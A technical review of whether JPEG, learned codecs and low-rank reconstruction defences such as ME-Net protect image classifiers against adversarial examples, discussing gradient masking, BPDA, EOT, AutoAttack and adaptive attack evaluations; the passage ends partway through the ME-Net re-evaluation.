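# Whether compression and low-rank representations provide robustness to adversarial examples

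## Adversarial examples, compression and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and return a score for each of several classes. A person still sees a horse in the altered photograph of a horse, but the network gives its highest score to another class. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013 and have proposed defences ever since. One recurring proposal is compression, which keeps fewer dimensions or fewer bits of the input, the network's internal activations or its weights. Discarding this detail may also remove the directions that an attacker exploits.

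Papers on compression make three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that compressed networks generalise better, meaning that their accuracy on new, unaltered images stays close to their accuracy on the training set. The second is that they withstand random noise, or attacks computed on a different network. The third, which is the one that matters for security, is that they withstand an attacker who targets them directly. Neither of the first two claims implies the third.

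### Budgets and robust accuracy

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example $x'$ as an input that is a small distance from the original image $x$ and that the network assigns to a class other than the true one. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed under a chosen measure of distance. The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and researchers scale these 3,072 values to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and is commonly 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

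The two budgets allow different attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, far more than the ℓ∞ limit allows. Units also vary between papers. Athalye and colleagues normalise ℓ2 distance by image size, so their budget of 0.005 is not on the same scale as 0.5.

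Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the share the network would classify correctly under every attack within that budget, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. A certificate removes this uncertainty for an individual image by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction, but few defences come with one.

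Measured robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and usually computes the perturbation from its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and tries it on another. Some papers call this a black-box attack, a term that also covers attacks that only query the target. The best CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack tested and 64% against transfer attacks. Reporting only the transfer result would have overstated the network's robustness by 18 points.

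### Projected gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for an ℓ∞ budget repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

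Here θ is the weights, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, because under an ℓ∞ limit a small step raises the loss most when every value moves by the full step size α. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid pixel range. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value that starts at its original setting can reach the limit in four steps. The attack continues after that because the slopes change as the image changes, and some values reverse direction. Runs usually begin at a random point within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker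 attack, takes a single step of size ε.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack restricted to gradients would do much better. The same paper turned the attack into a defence, adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

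where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a damaging δ for each training image, and ordinary training then lowers the loss on the damaged images. This remains the defence to beat. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, every model that is competitive on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such defences, relies on it.

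### What compression removes, and what it leaves

A defender can compress the input, the representation or the weights. Compressing the input, for example with JPEG, simplifies the image before it reaches the network. Compressing the representation, the vector of activations that the network computes at some layer, restricts what that layer can pass to the next. Compressing the weights replaces the network's matrices with smaller, sparser or less precise ones.

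Much of this work relies on the idea of rank. A matrix maps the sphere of all vectors of length 1 onto an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Real matrices seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so approximate rank ignores the very small ones. A matrix with singular values 10, 6, 0.02 and 0.01 has rank four, but deleting the last two changes its output for a vector of length 1 by at most 0.02, so for most purposes it behaves like a matrix of rank two. Low-rank matrices take less storage. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix of rank 10 can be stored as two thin matrices with 20,000 entries in total instead of a million. Representations can also have low approximate rank. When the representations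 of many images are stacked as the rows of a matrix and the mean is subtracted, the singular values measure how widely the data spread in each direction. If a few are much larger than the rest, the representations lie close to a subspace of few dimensions.

The hope behind compression is that natural images vary mainly along a few directions while adversarial perturbations use the rest. Suppose a defence projects each 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 image onto a fixed 100-dimensional subspace before classifying it. Take a perturbation of length 1 in a random direction. By symmetry each of 3,072 perpendicular axes carries on average 1/3072 of its squared length, so the 100 axes that survive carry about 3.3%, and the surviving part has length

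$$\sqrt{100/3072} \approx 0.18.$$

More than four-fifths of the length is gone. A perturbation that lies inside the subspace, however, passes through with its whole length.

A white-box attacker also does not need to work out where the subspace is. If $P$ denotes the projection, the network computes its loss on $Px$, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $x$ as $P\,\nabla L(Px)$. This gradient already lies in the subspace, so the projection leaves the steps of an ℓ2 attack unchanged. In an ℓ∞ attack, taking the sign of the gradient moves part of each step outside the subspace. The projection removes that part, but the rest still raises the loss. An attack computed on an unprojected network does not use this gradient and may be much less effective. Success against noise or transfer attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, particularly one based on compression.

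Projection can still reduce the effect of a perturbation. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length ε shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$ without the projection and by $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$ with it. The reduction depends on how much of $w$ lies outside the subspace, and how far this holds for a trained network has to be tested. In recent work, Huang and colleagues projected the representations of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks onto their top K principal components (the K directions of greatest spread) and measured accuracy on adversarial inputs. As K grew, robust accuracy first rose and then fell, with the peak at only 9 components for one network. This suggests that the perturbations lay disproportionately in the minor components.

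This strongly supports the intuition, with two reservations. First, the paper describes applying the projection to existing adversarial representations, so the attack apparently could not adapt to it. Second, lower rank did not consistently accompany greater robustness across training methods. Adding generated training images concentrated the information needed for classification in fewer components. The paper's own method, which aligns a classifier's features with those of an image-generating model, also raised robust accuracy, but it moved the peak from 9 components to 22, or from 11 to 23 when training also included generated images.

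### Masked gradients

PGD uses gradients to find adversarial examples. A defence can make these gradients uninformative without removing any of the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Compression is prone to this because it often involves rounding. The derivative of a rounding function is zero nearly everywhere, so differentiating through it gives an attack no direction in which to change the input.

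Athalye and colleagues identify three things that can make a model's gradients unreliable for attacks: operations that are non-differentiable or numerically unstable, randomness at test time, and very deep chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on unreliable gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially.

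Two of their techniques recur throughout the testing of compression defences. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose the defence applies a preprocessor $g$ before the classifier $f$. The attacker runs the true $g$ on the forward pass, and when computing gradients replaces it by a smooth stand-in. A preprocessor that aims to keep the image recognisable satisfies $g(x) \approx x$, so the identity function will often serve:

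$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass still has to use the true $g$. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack became far less effective or failed outright.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack randomised defences. If the defence applies a fresh random transformation $t$ to each input, the gradient from a single draw may mislead the attacker. The attacker therefore averages the gradient of $f(t(x))$ over many draws and follows the average, which approximates the gradient of the defence's expected output.

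Several symptoms of masking are visible without any new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, although an iterative attack can do everything a single step can.
- Transfer or other black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no budget at all fails to reach 100% success. It could turn every image uniform grey, so a failure here is a failure of the attack.
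- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes defences that looked more robust than they were under weak attacks. A network trained only against FGSM kept 77% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD at the same 8/255 budget. The loss of such networks rose sharply close to the image along the gradient direction and then fell, so a single large step overshot the peak. When the PGD budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, fell only from 73.5% to 70.0%, while that of a plain network adversarially trained with PGD fell from 29.5% to 8.0%. A stronger set of attacks at 8/255 cut Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy to 39.0%.

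A defence can show none of these signs and still fail, so researchers now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with some adaptive evaluation. One of the thirteen was ME-Net, which reconstructs images from low-rank approximations. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss whose maximum did not correspond to a misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used existing tools but studied each defence more closely, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

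### AutoAttack and the current yardstick

Some of the testing can be automated. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD overstates robustness. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice stalls the search. It also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can therefore leave PGD with a gradient of zeros, even though it changes none of the network's decisions.

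Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a targeted variant of the loss

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

in which $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, which defeats the confidence trick. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It produced lower robust accuracy than the papers had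 reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 points. They offered it as the "minimal test" for a new defence and disclaimed any idea that it was the ultimate attack.

The disclaimer matters for compression defences because three of the four attacks need gradients, which rounding can destroy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, admits only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop at test time. Many compression schemes would not qualify, and the leaderboard has corrected the scores of some that do. MeanSparse mildly compresses a network's representation by suppressing small variations of its features around their mean. When its designers added it to a network that scores 73.71% alone under AutoAttack, the score rose to 75.28%. Using BPDA inside the same attacks reduced it to 73.10%, which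 eliminated the apparent gain. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, which keeps the largest activations in each layer and zeroes the others, fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after extra restarts of two of the component attacks.

In spring 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The robust accuracy claimed for a compression defence at this budget should fall between 0.0% and 73.71%, and a higher figure would be grounds for suspicion. The record has stood for a while. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models in this category, none published after 2024, and named MeanSparse the most robust based on its uncorrected 75.28%. The best CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues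 trained in 2026 reached 72.03%.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading network adversarially on 300 million synthetic images. They predicted from smaller runs that more data and larger networks would raise robust accuracy only slowly, to a plateau near 90%. They also showed attacked images to a small group of people and estimated that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looks like its original label.

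## JPEG compression of the input image

JPEG is the easiest compression defence to try. The defender compresses each incoming image, decompresses it and classifies the result. Most computers can already run JPEG, and it works with any classifier. It is designed to discard detail that people barely notice, and attackers hide their perturbations in the same kind of detail.

### What JPEG discards

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, set out the steps. JPEG converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and halves the resolution of the colour channels in each dimension. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies a discrete cosine transform to every block. The transform rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, and the patterns range from a uniform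 block to a fine checkerboard. The transform itself loses nothing. The loss comes when JPEG divides each coefficient $C_{i,j}$ by a step size $Q_{i,j}$ and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$D_{i,j} = \mathrm{round}\left(C_{i,j}/Q_{i,j}\right).$$

Decompression multiplies $D_{i,j}$ by the step $Q_{i,j}$ and reverses the transform. In the standard table for brightness, the step is 16 for the uniform pattern and around 100 for the finest ones, so high frequencies lose the most precision. A quality setting between 0 and 100 rescales the table. Quality 50 leaves it unchanged, 75 halves the steps and 25 doubles them.

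Suppose a coefficient is 100 and its quantization step Q is 16. Since 100/16 = 6.25, JPEG stores 6 and decompression returns 96. If an attacker adds 3, the quotient becomes 6.44, which still rounds to 6, so the perturbation vanishes. But if the coefficient starts at 102, adding 3 raises the quotient from 6.38 to 6.56. JPEG then stores 7 and decompression returns 112 instead of 96, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 16. For a coefficient equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds, a small change δ crosses a threshold with probability δ/Q and then causes a jump of Q. The average change after rounding is therefore still δ. Rounding removes perturbations reliably only where the original coefficients cluster near zero, as the high-frequency coefficients of photographs usually do.

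Whether JPEG removes a perturbation also depends on the perturbation's size. An attacker who changes each of the 64 pixel values in a block by ε can shift a single coefficient by at most 8ε, and a random pattern of signs shifts each coefficient by about ε. When ε is 1/255, the typical shift is about 1 on the 0–255 scale, while the quantization steps for brightness at quality 75 run from 5 to about 60. When ε is 10/255, the typical shift is about 10, and many low-frequency coefficients will cross a rounding threshold.

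### Attackers who ignored the compression

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted that image classifiers learn mostly from JPEG files. A perturbation almost certainly moves an image out of the set of possible JPEG images, and recompressing the image might move it back. They tested this idea on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the pretrained network OverFeat, FGSM attacks and JPEG at quality 75. OverFeat classified 58% of the unaltered images correctly.

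| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after recompression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Recompression undid most of the damage at the smallest perturbation budget but little of it at the largest. To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, below the 23% without any treatment, which ruled out that explanation. They wrote that they did not understand why JPEG reversed small perturbations and called JPEG far from a solution. The size of the coefficient shifts relative to the quantization step sizes probably explains some of the pattern.

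Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues were more optimistic in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017). They retrained a network separately on images compressed at each of nine quality settings, from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks classified the incoming image at all nine settings, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label. They tested this ensemble on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, using FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.

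| Images | Original network | Ensemble with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.02 (about 5/255) | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| Traffic signs, unaltered | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM, ε = 0.08 (about 20/255) | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

These strong results come from transfer attacks, which were computed on the original network without JPEG, so they don't measure robustness to attacks that account for the compression. DeepFool is especially easy to defend against here because it stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push the image back. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop in its success came from JPEG at quality 100, which hardly compresses at all. Heavier compression helped only up to a point, after which JPEG's own artefacts caused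 errors. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same pattern and finds that standard JPEG did not stop newer attacks.

Das and colleagues considered an attacker who learns of the scheme. They attacked the retrained networks one at a time and found that the others were less affected. They suggested that a defender could switch to other quality settings if the ensemble became known. They reported no attack on the combined vote. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied three defences that combine several components and concluded that ensembles of weak defences are not strong.

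### Attacks that include the compression

Shin and Song gave the attacker a version of JPEG with usable gradients. Every step except the rounding is already easy to differentiate. They replaced the rounding, when computing the attack, by

$$\mathrm{round}(x) + \left(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\right)^3,$$

which differs from true rounding by at most 0.125 and has a non-zero slope nearly everywhere. They attacked a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet images and then measured its accuracy with an ordinary JPEG encoder. At quality 25 the network classified 60.2% of unaltered images correctly. A ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255 that ignored the compression left 52.0%, and one that included it left 12.9%. At 3/255 and quality 50, including the compression reduced accuracy from 30.4% to 0.6%.

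An attack on one quality setting often failed at the others, which is a possible reason to vary the setting. Perturbations that reduced accuracy to 12.9% at quality 25 reduced it only to 62.2% on the same network without JPEG. To fool several settings at once, Shin and Song combined the gradients from four versions of the network (no JPEG and qualities 75, 50 and 25), giving more weight to versions that the perturbation had not yet fooled. With a budget of 3/255, a single perturbation per image reduced accuracy to 1.0%, 1.1%, 4.6% and 10.6% respectively. They also tried to force a particular wrong class at 7/255. At quality 25, the success rate rose from 0.1% to 69.1%, which the paper reports as a 691-fold improvement. The 69.1% is more informative than the ratio because the baseline was a single success in 1,000 images.

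Some adversarial perturbations survive JPEG compression largely intact, and an attacker with access to gradients can find them. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) adds such perturbations to personal photographs to disrupt unauthorised deepfake generation. Its optimiser follows BPDA by replacing JPEG's rounding step with an approximation when computing gradients, in this case the identity function. This shifts the perturbation into the low and middle frequencies that survive compression.

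Athalye and colleagues re-tested a wider set of transformations that Guo and co-authors had proposed for ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG, and two randomised methods. One randomised method dropped pixels and filled them in smoothly, and the other rebuilt the image from patches of clean photographs. Guo and co-authors had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defence. They had not succeeded in attacking the defences with full knowledge of them, and they thought the attacker's lack of access to the randomness was crucial. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported accuracies and then attacked each transformation separately. BPDA with the identity as the stand-in was enough for JPEG and the brightness reduction, EOT was enough for cropping and rescaling, and the two together were enough for the randomised methods. The strongest defence's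 accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and co-authors had considered, and every attempt to force a chosen wrong class succeeded.

The identity function works as a crude substitute for rounding partly because, on average, rounding preserves the full size of a small change to a coefficient.

### Redesigning the rounding for networks

One reply is that standard JPEG uses the wrong step sizes, because its designers chose them for human eyes. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that FGSM perturbations spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies, while JPEG rounds coarsely only at the high ones. They instead used a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most across ordinary images, which presumably matter most to the network, and a step of 30 for the rest.

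The one-pass version of the design applies the new rounding to images as they reach the classifier. The two-pass version also applies it earlier, inside the camera, so every coefficient is already a multiple of its quantization step before the attacker perturbs the image. The perturbation shifts each coefficient by less than 8ε, so if the step is larger than 16ε, the shift is less than half a step and the second rounding restores the original value.

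In this idealised form, the argument holds against any attacker, even one who knows the quantisation table. But it requires the defender to control the camera, and it covers only small perturbations. A quantisation step of 20 protects against changes of up to 1.25 brightness levels per pixel. Protecting against changes of 8 levels (8/255) would need steps above 128, which are larger than any entry in the standard table at quality 50 and would destroy much of the image.

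Liu and colleagues first tested both versions against six attacks that ignored the defence, with 100 images per attack. MobileNet, a small network, averaged 3.5% accuracy without a defence, 21% with ordinary JPEG at quality 90, 56% with the one-pass version and 91% with the two-pass version. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.5% to 68.5%. They then ran 100 iterations of BPDA against the one-pass version on a different network, Inception v3.

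| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 74% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 45% | 61% |
| Feature Distillation, original steps | 10% | 77% |
| Feature Distillation, doubled steps | 42% | 76% |
| Feature Distillation, tripled steps | 60% | 74% |

Liu and colleagues deserve credit for running an adaptive attack and saying that the defence is not immune to it, but the 60% is weak evidence of robustness. They gave no perturbation budget for this test, and they did not test the two-pass version, which is the one with the supporting argument. The trend also has two possible explanations. Larger steps may remove more of the perturbation, but they also make the identity function a worse approximation of the compression, which may have made the attack less effective. Later results for ordinary JPEG make the second explanation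 plausible.

### Learned codecs

Those results come from Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, who tested JPEG alongside learned codecs. In a learned codec, one neural network encodes the image as a compact set of numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda \mathcal{D} - \beta \mathcal{R},$$

where the rate term estimates the number of bits, the distortion $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and the realism $\mathcal{R}$ measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. A codec trained for realism fills in lost detail. If compression removes the texture of some leaves, it will invent a plausible one. Räber and colleagues argue that this helps in two ways: the image stays close to what the classifier saw in training, and the invented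 detail obscures the perturbation.

Each combination of codec and classifier was attacked in several ways. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Hyperprior and ELIC are learned codecs trained for low distortion, HiFiC is trained for realism, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting.

| Codec | No attack | Attacker ignores codec | Gradients through codec, 10 steps | Strongest attack in this comparison |
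|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 0.02% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 9.01% | 4.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 21.18% |

Against JPEG, BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.01% when the identity function stood in for the codec on the backward pass. It reduced accuracy to 0.24% with a stand-in that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate the codec, although that attack also ran for 100 steps instead of 10. Testing only with the identity would have overstated JPEG's robustness, and the same may have happened with Feature Distillation.

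The Hyperprior codec is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack that used its true gradients had no effect, while one that ignored the codec cut accuracy to 27.16%. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradients with random numbers, the attack did about as well as before.

Repeating the compression also masks gradients, which can disable an attack while leaving the classifier as vulnerable as before. An earlier paper by the same four authors had reported that many rounds of JPEG strengthen the defence. *Keep It Real* attacked a 50-round defence with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 67.92% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it used a single round. Perturbations computed through 25 rounds barely harmed even an undefended network, whose accuracy fell from 80.64% to 78.94%.

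High-realism CRDR is the only codec in the table with accuracy above 10%, but its accuracy depends heavily on the number of attack steps. Räber and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 400 on a sample of 5,000 images. At 8/255, accuracy with high realism fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 10.86% after 50, 8.86% after 100 and 6.46% after 400. With low realism, it fell from 8.56% to 1.52%. At 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism.

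Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides robustness and that gradient masking does not explain the effect. Some of their evidence supports this. After 400 attack steps, high realism still has an advantage at every perturbation budget, and only part of that advantage comes from better accuracy on unaltered images. At 4/255, accuracy under attack is 31% of unattacked accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism. They also found that the loss around attacked images is about equally irregular at both settings.

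That comparison shows only that realism does not add to the masking. With either setting, the loss varied about six times as much as for the classifier alone. Attacking high-realism CRDR with gradients from a lower realism setting left 21.18% accuracy, compared with 24.32% using its own gradients, which should not happen if the true gradients are fully informative. When the defence applied CRDR several times, the best attack again used fewer rounds than the defence, and the paper acknowledges that some masking remains. Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 therefore came from stopping the attack early. The robustness that remains at 4/255 is more credible because accuracy had nearly levelled off by 400 steps, but all the evidence comes from variants of PGD, and a better attack could lower accuracy further.

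Even the ten-step results compare poorly with adversarial training. Räber and colleagues tested 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench that had 38.84% to 51.10% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adding high-realism CRDR in front of the models reduced the robust accuracy of every one by 5 to 8 points and also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Räber and colleagues suggest that the codec may discard features these models rely on.

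Computation time is a further obstacle to testing such defences. Classifying 100 images took 0.5 seconds without a codec and 2 seconds with CRDR, which is fast enough for a 400-step attack. It took over an hour with diffusion purification, which removes perturbations by adding noise to the image and then generating a clean version. Räber and colleagues used PGD with EOT to attack a weakened version of one such defence at 8/255. They needed two data-centre processors for two days to attack 64 images, and estimated that accuracy fell from 70.7% to about 20%. They left out codecs based on diffusion models, which give the most realistic reconstructions, because attacking them at scale required too much computation. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

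## Low-rank image reconstruction and three related defences

JPEG works because most photographs need only a few of its wave patterns. A low-rank matrix also usually gives a good approximation to a photograph's grid of pixel values. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property as a defence. It deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps with a low-rank estimate, which should preserve the photograph and break up the perturbation.

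ME-Net is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020. Three of the others also involve compression. The robust sparse Fourier transform compresses the image, k-winners-take-all compresses the activations, and EMPIR compresses both weights and activations.

### How ME-Net rebuilds an image

Rank here describes a single image, whereas the rank of a set of representations describes how the representations of many images vary together. In ME-Net, Yang and colleagues place the three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 image side by side to form a 32 × 96 matrix, which has at most 32 non-zero singular values. They counted how many singular values were needed to capture 90% of an image's energy, which is the sum of its squared singular values. Fewer than five were enough for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images. They expected adversarial perturbations to have a more local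 structure, which a low-rank estimate would tend to lose.

The defence keeps each pixel with probability $p$ and sets the rest to zero. This disrupts the perturbation but also damages the image, so the next step estimates the missing values. Yang and colleagues tried three methods. Universal singular value thresholding (USVT) computes the singular values of the masked matrix and discards the small ones. Random deletion acts like noise, which spreads thinly over all the singular directions, while most of the image lies in a few of them. Nuclear-norm minimisation instead solves

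$$\min_{\hat{M}} \|\hat{M}\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{M}_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ for all } (i,j)\in\Omega,$$

where $X$ is the masked image, Ω is the set of surviving positions and the nuclear norm $\|\hat{M}\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Finding the matrix of lowest rank directly is computationally hard. The nuclear norm is a convex substitute that tends to push small singular values to zero. The third method, Soft-Impute, speeds this up by replacing the constraint with a penalty.

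ME-Net makes ten masked and rebuilt copies of each training image, using a range of values for $p$, and trains an ordinary network on them. At test time it applies one new random mask, rebuilds the image and classifies the result. It can also use adversarial training, with BPDA supplying gradients for the reconstruction step.

### The original tests of ME-Net

Yang and colleagues reported results for several levels of masking on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The networks in this table had no adversarial training.

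| Share of pixels kept | Unaltered images | Transfer attack, 40 steps | White-box BPDA, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 94.9% | 91.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–80% | 92.1% | 81.8% | 35.1% |
| 40–60% | 89.2% | 70.9% | 41.6% |

The three versions rank in opposite orders under the transfer attack and the white-box attack, so choosing the level of masking by its resistance to transfer attacks would select the version most vulnerable to a white-box attack.

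Without adversarial training, ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy after 1,000 steps of BPDA, far more than the other preprocessing defences in the comparison. With adversarial training it reached 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same architecture. The gain was larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where accuracy rose from 47.1% to 69.4%. SVHN images have especially low rank, and Yang and colleagues took the larger gain as a sign that ME-Net was exploiting this low-rank structure.

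Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One rebuilt the image first, computed a perturbation for the rebuilt version and applied it to the original. The other projected each gradient onto the main singular directions of the image so that the perturbation would survive the low-rank step. ME-Net's accuracy under these attacks was 41.5% and 64.9% respectively without adversarial training, and 62.5% and 74.7% with it. Yang and colleagues concluded that ME-Net was robust to adaptive attacks. But plain BPDA had reduced accuracy further, both with and without adversarial training, so the tailored attacks were weaker than the general one and added no evidence of robustness.

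Another test repeated a 100-step attack from several random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. Going from 10 restarts to 50 reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained ME-Net from 48.7% to 44.8%, and that of adversarial training alone from 43.4% to 41.7%. ME-Net's advantage therefore shrank from 5.3 points to 3.1 and might have shrunk further with more restarts.

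### Averaging over the masks

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original attacks had not handled the random masks properly. A gradient computed from a single mask is noisy, and restarting the attack doesn't fix this because each restart uses equally noisy gradients. The two query-only attacks in the original tests also tend to do poorly against randomised defences.

They first reproduced the BPDA attack with 200 steps and then added EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at every step. If the mask-specific parts of the gradients are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about $\sqrt{40}\approx 6$ and leaves the part common to all masks.

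| Version of ME-Net | BPDA | BPDA, averaged over 40 masks |
|---|---|---|
| USVT, ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| USVT, adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm, ordinary training | not reported | 13% |

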